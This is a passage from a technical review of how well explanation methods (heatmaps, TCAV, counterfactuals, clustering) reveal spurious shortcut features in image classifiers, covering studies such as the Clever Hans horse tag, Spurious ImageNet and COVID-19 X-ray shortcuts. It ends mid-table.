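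Another approach is to compute explanations for a whole class and sort them into groups, so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs and 20 classes. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.)

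In one comparison, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier performed about equally well on horses, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that summarises small local patterns statistically. Average precision measures how well a model ranks photographs of a class above all others.

The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that passes the model's output back through its layers until every pixel has a share of it. The grouping then took four steps:

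1. Compute a heatmap for every horse photograph.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 values.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and divide the resulting network into groups with few links between them.
4. Look at examples from each group.

For the Fisher vector classifier, this gave four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two highlighted a source tag, a line of text naming the photograph's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs, all from one website about horses, have this tag in a lower corner. The tag probably formed two groups because it appears in different places on the grid for upright and wide photographs.

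Grouping the photographs themselves sorted them by colour and layout, so it did not reveal the tag. Grouping the neural network's heatmaps didn't reveal it either, because the network didn't use the tag.

The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at single heatmaps, so this result only shows that grouping can recover a known flaw. Grouping also revealed a flaw they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, which is stronger evidence that the method is useful. The neural network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of photographs that weren't square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heatmaps highlighted it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

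Both flaws have a fixed position in the picture, which suits a method that compares heatmaps point by point. Snow that appears on the left in one photograph and on the right in another would be harder to find this way.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the role of the tag by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph that the Fisher vector classifier had classified correctly, the classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag had practically no effect on the neural network.

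### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues turned this kind of edit into a rate, which they call the spurious score. It uses images that don't contain the feature and that the classifier doesn't assign to the class $c$ that the feature would favour:
$$\text{spurious score}=\frac{\text{images that switch to } c \text{ when the feature is added}}{\text{all images tested}} .$$

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 photographs of animals without snow, and the classifier labels 200 of them "wolf". Those 200 can't switch to "wolf", so the engineer sets them aside and adds snow to the other 800. If 720 of them switch, the score is 0.90.

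Testing more images gives a more precise score. A score of 0.90 from 720 of 800 images has a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. If the same score comes from 18 of 20 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

Adding snow also covers whatever was there before, so the test needs a control. The engineer can paste equally large areas of sand into the same 800 photographs. If only 40 switch to "wolf", most of the effect comes from the snow, but if 600 switch, the pasting itself is probably the cause.

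Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every class and feature they tested. They chose these limits to get clear-cut models for an experiment, so the limits make a poor safety standard. A model that scores 0.3 falls between them, but the feature still changes its answer in 240 of 800 photographs.

The score also doesn't count changes in probability that leave the classifier's answer the same. If snow raises the probability of "wolf" from 0.05 to 0.45 in every photograph of a husky, but the classifier still answers "husky", the score is 0. Reporting the average change in probability alongside the score solves this.

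### Removing a feature

An engineer can add snow to photographs of other animals to test whether it can produce the label "wolf". To test whether snow is necessary for the classifier to label actual wolves correctly, the engineer can remove it from wolf photographs and count how many lose the label. The two tests can give very different results. In the earlier wolf photograph, the snow alone was enough for "wolf", but hiding it barely lowered the probability, so an engineer who ran only the removal test would have missed the problem.

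The removed feature has to be replaced with something, so the problems with fills return. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that a box large enough to conceal an object's outline may hide much of the picture. Copying the surrounding texture over a small feature, such as a tag, usually changes little else. Editing an area of the same size elsewhere in the photograph shows how much of the effect comes from the retouching.

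### Swapping backgrounds

Pasting an animal onto snow, grass and sand changes the background but not the animal. It also leaves a bright fringe along the fur, scraps of the old background between the legs, and shadows that point the wrong way. The animal may look too large or too small for the new scene.

All of these can lower accuracy even if the classifier ignores the background. *Noise or Signal* largely controls for them by comparing backgrounds from the object's own class with random ones, since both versions involve cutting and pasting. For example, if accuracy were 90% on the original photographs, 85% with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class, and 70% with random backgrounds, pasting would account for about 5 points and the change in the background's class for 15.

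A swap replaces the whole background, so if the drop is large, the engineer still has to find out whether the classifier used the snow, the trees or the overall brightness.

### Generated counterfactual pairs

An image generator can produce a pair of pictures that differ in one respect. In a targeted edit, the engineer specifies the difference, such as "add snow". To produce a counterfactual, the software changes the image as little as it can until the classifier gives a different answer, and the engineer then looks at what changed. This can reveal features that a small region of the image can't show, such as the size of an object or the colours of the whole picture.

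The main risk is changing several features at once. DeGrave and colleagues trained generators to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like X-rays of patients with it, and vice versa. The generators changed the text markers and image borders, but they also changed the lungs in ways that match real signs of the disease. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label, but we can't tell from this which of the changes caused the switch.

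Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe further problems with these generators. Some tend to change features that cover few pixels, so they may miss a large background. Others fail to flip the classifier's answer or keep producing the same kind of change. A generator can also flip the answer by adding a faint pattern that people can't see, as in an adversarial example. Subtracting the original image from the edited one reveals such patterns and any unwanted edits elsewhere.

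### Real photographs of the feature alone

Neuhaus and colleagues collect real photographs that show the feature without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. If the classifier labels the feeder photograph "hummingbird", a pasted edge or fill can't be the cause, because the photograph is unedited.

To find candidate features, researchers divided the score that a ResNet50 gives each ImageNet class into components that each respond to a different pattern in the training photographs. For each class, a person looked at ten components and the photographs that activated them most. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. A second person then checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. For example, graffiti raised the score for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala", and a jet of water for "fireboat".

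A feeder was fully visible in about 15% of the training photographs for the hummingbird class. Held-out accuracy can't reveal that the classifiers rely on the feeder, because feeders appear in the benchmark only with hummingbirds. In some of the collected photographs, bees were sitting on the feeder, and the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Neuhaus and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well a classifier separates these photographs from ImageNet test photographs of the real class. For hummingbirds, the AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph with only the feature. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

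| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 used for the search | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

An AUC of 0.630 means that the ResNet50 ranked the wrong photograph higher in 37% of pairs. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, helped the other two models, probably in part because the collection has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Flagpoles and bookshops remained difficult.

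Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers gave the wrong answer. The dataset therefore contains hard cases and can't show how often bird feeders cause errors in general. It may also be harder for models similar to those four.

They also call their measure a "spurious score", but a high value is good, unlike in the score by Adebayo and colleagues. A classifier with a high AUC can still give wrong answers. If every feeder gets a "hummingbird" probability of 0.90 and every real hummingbird gets 0.99, the AUC is 1, yet the classifier labels every feeder "hummingbird". An engineer who collects 75 photographs of empty snowfields should therefore also count how many the classifier labels "wolf".

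These models date from 2022 or earlier, but Bender and colleagues cite recent evidence that large models trained on varied data still learn shortcuts. For example, models for tissue images pick up differences between scanners and laboratories.

### The COVID-19 X-ray study

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources could predict the label. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way to find out what the networks would learn.

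In their first dataset, the positives came from a repository of images from publications and websites, and the negatives came from a single American hospital. In the second, both came from the Valencia region of Spain, but from different repositories. They trained networks on each dataset and tested each network on both.

On held-out X-rays from the same dataset, DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995. On the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost between 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. (The Allen School article describes this as accuracy falling by half, which is a different and more severe loss.)

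A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset. The positive labels in Valencia came from laboratory tests, so some patients may have had no visible signs in the lungs. But the drop remained when they counted as positive only the X-rays in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

Heatmaps then suggested which parts of the images the networks were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted features that radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19: the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the corners of the image or the diaphragm.

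DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. They measured the output in log odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%.

| X-ray | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −13.86 (about one in a million) | −0.01 (49.8%) |
| Positive | 10.00 (99.995%) | 4.37 (98.7%) |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the letters. None lowered the classifier's output for the positive X-ray as much as swapping the letters did. The reported significance level implies that only four raised its output for the negative X-ray more than the letters did.

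Swapping the markers multiplied the negative X-ray's odds of COVID-19 by about a million, so the letters clearly influence the network. But neither X-ray's predicted probability crossed 50%, so a spurious score would count no switches in this pair. The positive X-ray kept its label with the negative one's marker, so something else in the picture also supported that label. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive ones, raised the log odds of COVID-19 by about 6.5.

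The direction of the X-ray beam was another possible shortcut. In the Valencia dataset, the beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the positive images but only 4.7% of the negative ones. A classifier that recognised only the beam's direction would have reached an AUC of 0.77 on that dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results on outside data don't rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts also work on that data. Networks could recognise the direction of the beam and the patient's sex in both datasets. If more men than women have the disease in both datasets, a classifier can improve its results on both by recognising men. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the share directly.

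A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, examines the data instead of the classifier. It uses models designed to respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, one of which supplied the Valencia positives. An engineer can run this test before training a classifier, but only for properties someone has thought of.

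### Rechecking after a repair

Once tests confirm that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, the engineer can collect better data, retrain the classifier or correct its output. Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to whether the fix worked, for the same reason that it didn't reveal the problem.

Bender and colleagues give an example from a toxicity test in which researchers count follicles in rat ovaries. A classifier has to tell primordial follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are usually larger too.

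| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A classifier that used only size would be right on 1,235 of the 1,507 images, or 82%. To detect this reliance on size, Bender and colleagues calculate the accuracy in each of the four groups and take the average. The size-only classifier would get 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, for an average of 50%. Their original classifier averaged 65.9%.

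They repaired it with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. The software generates a counterfactual for each training image, and a "teacher" decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If only the size changed, the counterfactual keeps the original label. The software adds the labelled counterfactuals to the training data, retrains the classifier and repeats the process. This raised the average group accuracy for follicles to 83.9%, compared with 79.8% for the next best method.

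In most of Bender and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was another model, trained on data without the artificial spurious correlation. Few engineers have such a model, and those who do could use it as their classifier. Human teachers also improved a classifier, but they were tested only on simple pictures of squares. The results also depended heavily on the generator. On tissue images, the preferred generator raised the average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three others brought no improvement or lowered it.

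To choose between repaired versions, they generate counterfactuals for the validation images and measure the share that the teacher accepts, which they call feedback accuracy. For a classifier of smiling faces, the counterfactuals changed a copyright tag before the repair and the facial expression after it. This check needs no labels for the spurious feature, but it uses the same kind of generator and teacher as the repair, so it may miss the same problems. Real photographs of the feature without the object provide an independent test.

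A repair can work even if it slightly lowers held-out accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues propose *SpuFix*, which removes the positive contribution of each spurious component from a class's score without retraining. For the ResNet50 in their search, it raised the mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost answers had been right for the wrong reason, such as "puck" for cropped photographs in which no puck was visible. A repair that works on one model may barely help another. For the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.850 to 0.859.

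The engineer should repeat the spurious score, the removal test and their controls on images that were not used in the repair. The engineer should also recompute the regions. If the repair involved retraining, retraining a second copy without the repair helps as a comparison, since a new random start alone can change the results. For vision transformers, the ratio that Kang and colleagues introduced in 2026 allows a quick comparison across a whole validation set, but it can fall simply because squares inside the object's box gained influence.

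A repaired classifier may also switch to another shortcut. Many of the horse photographs without a source tag show riding tournaments, and the Fisher vector classifier had already learned to use the hurdles. Removing every tag from the training data could lower the spurious score for the tag to zero but leave a classifier that relies on hurdles instead. The engineer has to inspect new explanations for the whole class, including those that don't involve the repaired feature.

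## How often explanations reveal a planted wrong feature

An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on a wrong feature can test for it directly. It is harder to tell whether explanations help people identify such a feature in the first place, because nobody knows in advance which wrong features an ordinary classifier relies on. Researchers therefore plant a spurious feature in the training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and then check whether the explanations point to it and whether people notice.

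Detection rates in these experiments depend mainly on how visible the feature is, whether the person already suspects it, and whether the inspected images contain it.

### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues planted features in three sets of images: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The features were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each feature appeared in the training images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, only the pre-puberty class had the tag. The researchers used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on a planted feature ("flawed") and which didn't ("normal").

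They tested four feature attribution methods that use gradients to score individual pixels: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (an average over 50 noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. They did not test methods that hide superpixels, such as LIME, or methods that search for a sufficient region.

To compare heatmaps, they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They interpret 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Their three measures are:

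- **Known feature:** how closely the flawed model's heatmap for an image with the feature matches an ideal heatmap that highlights only the feature. High values are good.
- **Unknown feature:** how closely the flawed model's heatmap for an image without the feature matches the normal model's. A high value means that the heatmap gives no warning.
- **False alarm:** how closely the normal model's heatmap for an image with the feature matches the flawed model's. A high value means that the normal model also seems to rely on the feature. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

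The table shows the tag's values for two of the methods. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were within 0.10 of Integrated Gradients on every measure.

| | Hands, Integrated Gradients | Hands, Guided Backpropagation | Dogs, Integrated Gradients | Dogs, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known feature | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Unknown feature | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
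| False alarm, compared with ideal heatmap | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The first row shows that the flawed models' heatmaps highlighted the tag. In the last row, however, the normal models' heatmaps for the dog photographs matched the ideal "tag only" heatmap almost as closely, although those models barely responded to the tag. With plain gradients, the normal models even scored higher than the flawed ones (0.76 vs. 0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted in a dog photograph would therefore have learned very little about whether the model relied on it. Part of the similarity may come from the large blank areas that both heatmaps share, but this doesn't make the heatmaps easier to interpret.

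Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the methods don't reveal an unknown feature. The values support this less clearly than the paper suggests. On the paper's own scale, 0.35 and 0.39 indicate weak similarity, so the flawed and normal models' heatmaps did differ. But two normal models with different random starts might differ just as much, and none of the measures makes that comparison. The conclusion is probably still right, because an engineer has only one model's heatmap and no normal model to compare it with.

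The blurred background was much harder to detect. With Integrated Gradients, the known-feature measure fell to 0.19 for hands, 0.17 for knees and 0.31 for dogs, so the heatmaps barely matched the ideal even when the researchers knew where to look. (Another table in the appendix gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hands, so the exact numbers need caution.)

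### Concept scores and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't highlight regions. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and the software finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates them from other images. It then checks whether a small step in that direction raises the class's score.

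TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them explicitly, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of flawed and normal models did not differ significantly. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It is therefore better suited to checking for a wrong feature that someone already suspects than to finding one that nobody suspects.

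Influence functions rank the training images by how much each affects the model's error on a given test image. For a test image with the planted feature, the flawed model's top-ranked training images contained the feature more often. But more of them came from the correct class, which people usually take as a sign of a good model. Someone who didn't notice the feature could therefore trust the flawed model more.

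Some tools search for concepts automatically by dividing images into segments, such as superpixels, and grouping similar ones. In a side experiment, Adebayo and colleagues ran several segmentation algorithms on images with the planted features. The tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and the approach did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Ratings from 200 people

Two hundred people then judged models that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and about a quarter had no experience with machine learning. Only some were told that the model might rely on spurious features. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

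| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been told about spurious features did not conclusively reject the flawed model with any of the methods. Among those who had been told, only the ones who saw TCAV scores rejected it.

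People who had not been told about the planted feature rated the flawed model one point lower when they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV than when they saw only predictions, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. The lower rating was still a 3, the middle of the scale, so these people had doubts but had not found the fault. With influential training images, the normal model also got a 3, which suggests that people were cautious in general rather than detecting the fault.

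One-point differences should also be interpreted cautiously. People who had been told about spurious features but saw no explanations preferred the flawed model, for no obvious reason.

### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin and colleagues measured understanding instead of trust by asking people to predict a classifier's answers on new pictures, since someone who understands its rule should be able to apply it. They recruited 1,150 participants online for three tasks, and about 240 per task remained after screening. Each person saw only one kind of explanation.

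A participant studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without explanations. The participant did this three times. Hiding the explanations during the test matters because a participant could otherwise get the answer from a heatmap without learning the classifier's rule.

The first task repeated the husky and wolf example with a similarly biased classifier that was wrong on half of the pictures. A participant who only named the animal would therefore have predicted its answer about half the time. The second task used photographs of leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

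The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer correctly in the last session. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes. The uninformative map highlights the eye-catching parts of the picture and doesn't use the classifier.

| Explanation | Husky vs. wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
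|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Uninformative map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped people significantly more than no explanation over the three sessions with huskies and wolves. The uninformative map didn't help, so people benefited from what the heatmaps showed and not just from having something highlighted. The 2016 LIME study lacked this control, and adding it makes the original result more believable.

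Occlusion is the most similar of these methods to the ones that hide superpixels, since it also covers parts of the image and reruns the classifier. Its success is some evidence that LIME would work too, but it is not conclusive because LIME hides about half the image at a time.

None of the six attribution methods helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps showed people where to look but not what to look for, such as the shape of an ear. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked. The methods were less useful when these areas looked more alike, and the foxes' highlighted areas looked very similar with every method.

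The usual automatic scores didn't predict which methods would help people. On the two tasks where explanations did help, some of the least useful methods did best on the common test that hides the highest-ranked pixels first. So an engineer who chooses a method by such a score can't assume it will make faults easier for colleagues to find.

### Tags, bright lines and a covered corner

The most direct comparison that includes LIME is *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023), which used chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise an enlarged heart and planted one of three features: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area across the bottom of the image. They added the feature to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and to none of the negative ones. They used the same percentages in the test images,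 so accuracy rose as the feature became more common and was almost perfect at 100%.

They compared five methods on the ResNet50:

- Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which use gradients.
- Gifsplanation, which generates a changed version of the X-ray that gets the opposite answer.
- LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image.

A sixth method, Attri-Net, is a separate classifier that draws a heatmap for each disease and bases its prediction on those heatmaps.

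The main measure, confounder sensitivity, is
$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{feature pixels among the top 10\% of all pixels}}{\text{all feature pixels}} ,$$
where the top 10% are the pixels the explanation ranks highest. A random ranking would score 0.1 on average. A feature that covers 20% of the image can't score above 0.5, because at most half of it fits into the top 10%. Comparisons between features of different sizes are therefore not entirely fair. A second measure checks whether the explanation changes when the planted feature is added or removed.

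SHAP was the best of the five methods for the ResNet50. It highlighted tags extremely well but did poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues explain that the tag is small enough for SHAP's superpixels to cover completely. They used the "partition" version of SHAP with its default settings but don't describe how it divided the X-rays, so it isn't clear how much the result depends on that division. They also ran LIME with default settings, so its weaker result may be due as much to the patches or the fill as to the method. Attri-Net was the most consistent across the three features, but an engineer can't use it to check an existing classifier.

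Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the feature, which matches the false alarms on the dog photographs. Tong and Kagal (2020) had earlier also found that explanations were poor at estimating how biased an image classifier was. They warned that interpreting the explanations could introduce further bias and sometimes took a lot of human effort.

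The test was fairly easy in one respect, because Sun and colleagues used only images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed the feature, up to 100 per condition. The feature therefore matters for every image tested, but the results don't cover weaker reliance. This selection also creates a problem at 0%, where they say a good explanation should ignore the feature, even though it changed the predicted class of every selected image.

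They also knew where the feature was, and no people took part. Their conclusion that SHAP can reliably identify faulty behaviour therefore applies to checking explanations against a known answer. They leave to future work the question of whether a radiologist who saw the same picture would suspect the tag.

Sun and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. In a 2020 experiment, Adebayo and others tested attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on a classifier of birds and dogs with planted backgrounds. Many of the methods, which numbered 15 according to a NeurIPS conference review of the paper, detected the backgrounds. But the people in the experiment judged the models mainly by their wrong predictions rather than by unexpected explanations.

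### A dispute about the measures

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. To show this, they invented three sets of heatmaps for the task of classifying hearts and ovals with a planted stripe. The ideal heatmaps highlighted exactly what each model used, the noisy ones added random values, and the random ones contained only random values.

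The Explainer Divergence Score uses a second model, the detector, in place of the human user. The detector takes a heatmap and predicts whether it came from a flawed or a normal classifier, and its accuracy is the score. An accuracy of 0.5 means that the detector learned nothing useful from the heatmaps.

| Heatmaps | Detector accuracy | Known feature | Unknown feature | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
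| Ideal | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The detector's accuracy falls to chance for random heatmaps, while the older measures hardly change. A known-feature score of 0.97 would look excellent to anyone who didn't know that random heatmaps get the same. (The ideal heatmaps don't reach 1, because for ordinary ovals without a stripe the flawed and normal models have the same heatmap.)

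The criticism is fair, but the effect it reports seems suspiciously large. Adebayo and colleagues estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023, while Cardozo and colleagues got 0.97 or more with random heatmaps. The index contains constants that push it towards 1 when pixel values vary little, so the results may differ because the two groups scaled their heatmaps differently. If so, random heatmaps might have scored much lower in the original experiment. Even so, a report that uses such an index should include the value for random heatmaps.

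The score has a basis in information theory. The best possible detector has an average error, in bits, of
$$\ell \approx 1-D_{JS} ,$$
where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of heatmaps from flawed and normal models. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In practice the detectors were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy.

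They then tested real explanations on two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. For each planted feature, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal classifiers, used 70 of each to train the detector, and tested it on the other 30 of each. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the detector was 72% to 83% accurate on flat shapes and 99% to 100% accurate on shapes in a three-dimensional scene. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that did not contain the feature and did not belong to the affected class, where people see nothing unusual in the heatmaps.

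Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about unknown spurious features that people can't perceive. The feature was unknown to the person looking at the heatmap, but the detector had learned from 140 classifiers with known labels, half of which relied on that same planted feature. An engineer who has one classifier and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no such training data.

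The detector may also have picked up a side effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the planted feature. Two sets of classifiers trained on different data can differ in many ways, and a detector will use any difference that separates them. Ruling this out would require classifiers that were trained on the same altered images but didn't learn to rely on the feature.

### How engineers search for faults

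Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched practitioners at work, starting with 18 interviews about how people debug image classifiers. Participants typically formed a hypothesis about the model from a single image and then looked at more, but most did not check whether the hypothesis was right. Some wanted a summary across images, such as the share of "gila woodpecker" predictions for which the model used a cactus.

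The researchers then built a tool that showed SmoothGrad heatmaps, a table of errors by class, and lists of features that crowd workers had named in the heatmaps. In 18 one-hour sessions, practitioners used the tool to decide whether a classifier for ten bird species was ready for use. Their experience with image models ranged from none to more than four years.

The classifier had several planted faults. All training photographs of gila woodpeckers contained a cactus, but some test photographs didn't, so relying on the cactus caused visible errors. Water appeared with hooded mergansers in both the training and the test photographs, so the classifier identified those birds correctly even though it was relying on the water.

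On average, participants identified 3.5 faults along with a way to correct them, and the best found seven. (The paper's charts leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two and did not want to look at features.) But participants didn't think to check whether correct answers were based on wrong features unless the researchers nudged them. They started from the errors in the table and often forgot that the classifier might also rely on the wrong feature for a class with high accuracy. Some found the problem by accident while investigating something else.

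Checking image regions is supposed to reveal when a classifier relies on a wrong feature. Participants could open the heatmaps for the mergansers but had little reason to. Including confident correct predictions in the inspection plan addresses this problem more reliably than improving the heatmaps would.

Balayn and colleagues describe two other mistakes. Some participants assumed that any feature the heatmap highlighted in a correct prediction must be good, and then judged the features in wrong predictions by comparing them with those. Another participant decided after a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour, and looked at more species only to confirm this.

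The lists of named features helped with both problems. Participants could see "water" or "cactus" in a list for a whole class without opening any photographs, and five used the lists this way. But the most experienced participants preferred the heatmaps they already knew. The lists also depend on crowd workers interpreting the heatmaps correctly, and making them for a large collection is expensive.

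The study had no group that worked without explanations, so it can't show how many faults the explanations helped people find. The participants also weren't bird experts. An expert checking X-rays might notice an irrelevant feature sooner, or more easily think of a medical reason for it.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier of sheep and cows had learned to rely on a planted red patch, and it labelled a sheep without the patch "cow". The Grad-CAM heatmap for that photograph couldn't show the patch, because the patch wasn't there. The paper's method revealed the patch by finding the training image that had most influenced the prediction and highlighting the pixels responsible.

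The example matters for any method that works on a single image. Hiding parts of the sheep photograph can show which pixels support "cow", but not that the classifier chose "cow" because the red patch was missing. Adding a suspected feature to the image reveals this kind of error, as does looking at correctly classified sheep that have the patch.

*Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions mainly follow how salient a feature is, so a highlighted feature may not be informative for the task at all. It uses the watermark on the horse photographs to show how the opposite belief spreads. Researchers saw the watermark in a heatmap and found that it was linked to the class, and readers concluded that the heatmap method systematically reveals shortcuts. But the researchers also edited photographs and confirmed that the classifier relied on the watermark. The objection therefore applies to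 the heatmap alone, and the false alarms on the dog photographs support it.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested heatmap grouping, the method that had revealed the horse tag. They deliberately made the test hard by using little data and a spurious feature that almost always appeared with its class, even in the validation images. Grouping worked poorly when the feature was complex or when very few images broke the pattern. This is a serious limitation because an engineer most needs to find those few images.

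Delzer and Bender mainly compared ways to correct a classifier, and found that methods based on explanations generally did better than others. Most of the methods needed to know which images contained the spurious feature. When images were grouped using heatmaps instead of correct labels, errors in finding the feature carried over into the correction.

New test collections vary the planted feature more systematically. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), an evaluation of training methods that use explanations, pastes pictures of clothing onto photographs and adds a coloured patch, a matching background or a tint over the whole image. The planted feature matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One test set keeps the same percentage, while another assigns the feature at random among the ten classes, so it matches only 10% of the time. The difference in accuracy between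 the two test sets measures how much the classifier relies on the feature, without using explanations. The tint is useful because it covers the object and the background equally, so no region stands out.

In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 online participants judged how well generated pictures matched the areas a classifier attends to. This measures agreement between two explanations, not whether anyone would notice a fault. The paper also describes a classifier whose five most important features for "dog sled" did not include a sled.

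In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people marked spurious concepts in models designed to be interpretable. One model shows ten image patches for each concept, which is similar to looking at small regions. But the instructions used wolves in snow as an example of the problem and told people to mark any concept that did not focus on the correct object, so they knew what kind of fault to look for, unlike the people in the blind half of the 2022 study.

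### Why the results differ

The studies seem to contradict one another, but they mostly tested different situations.

| Situation | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
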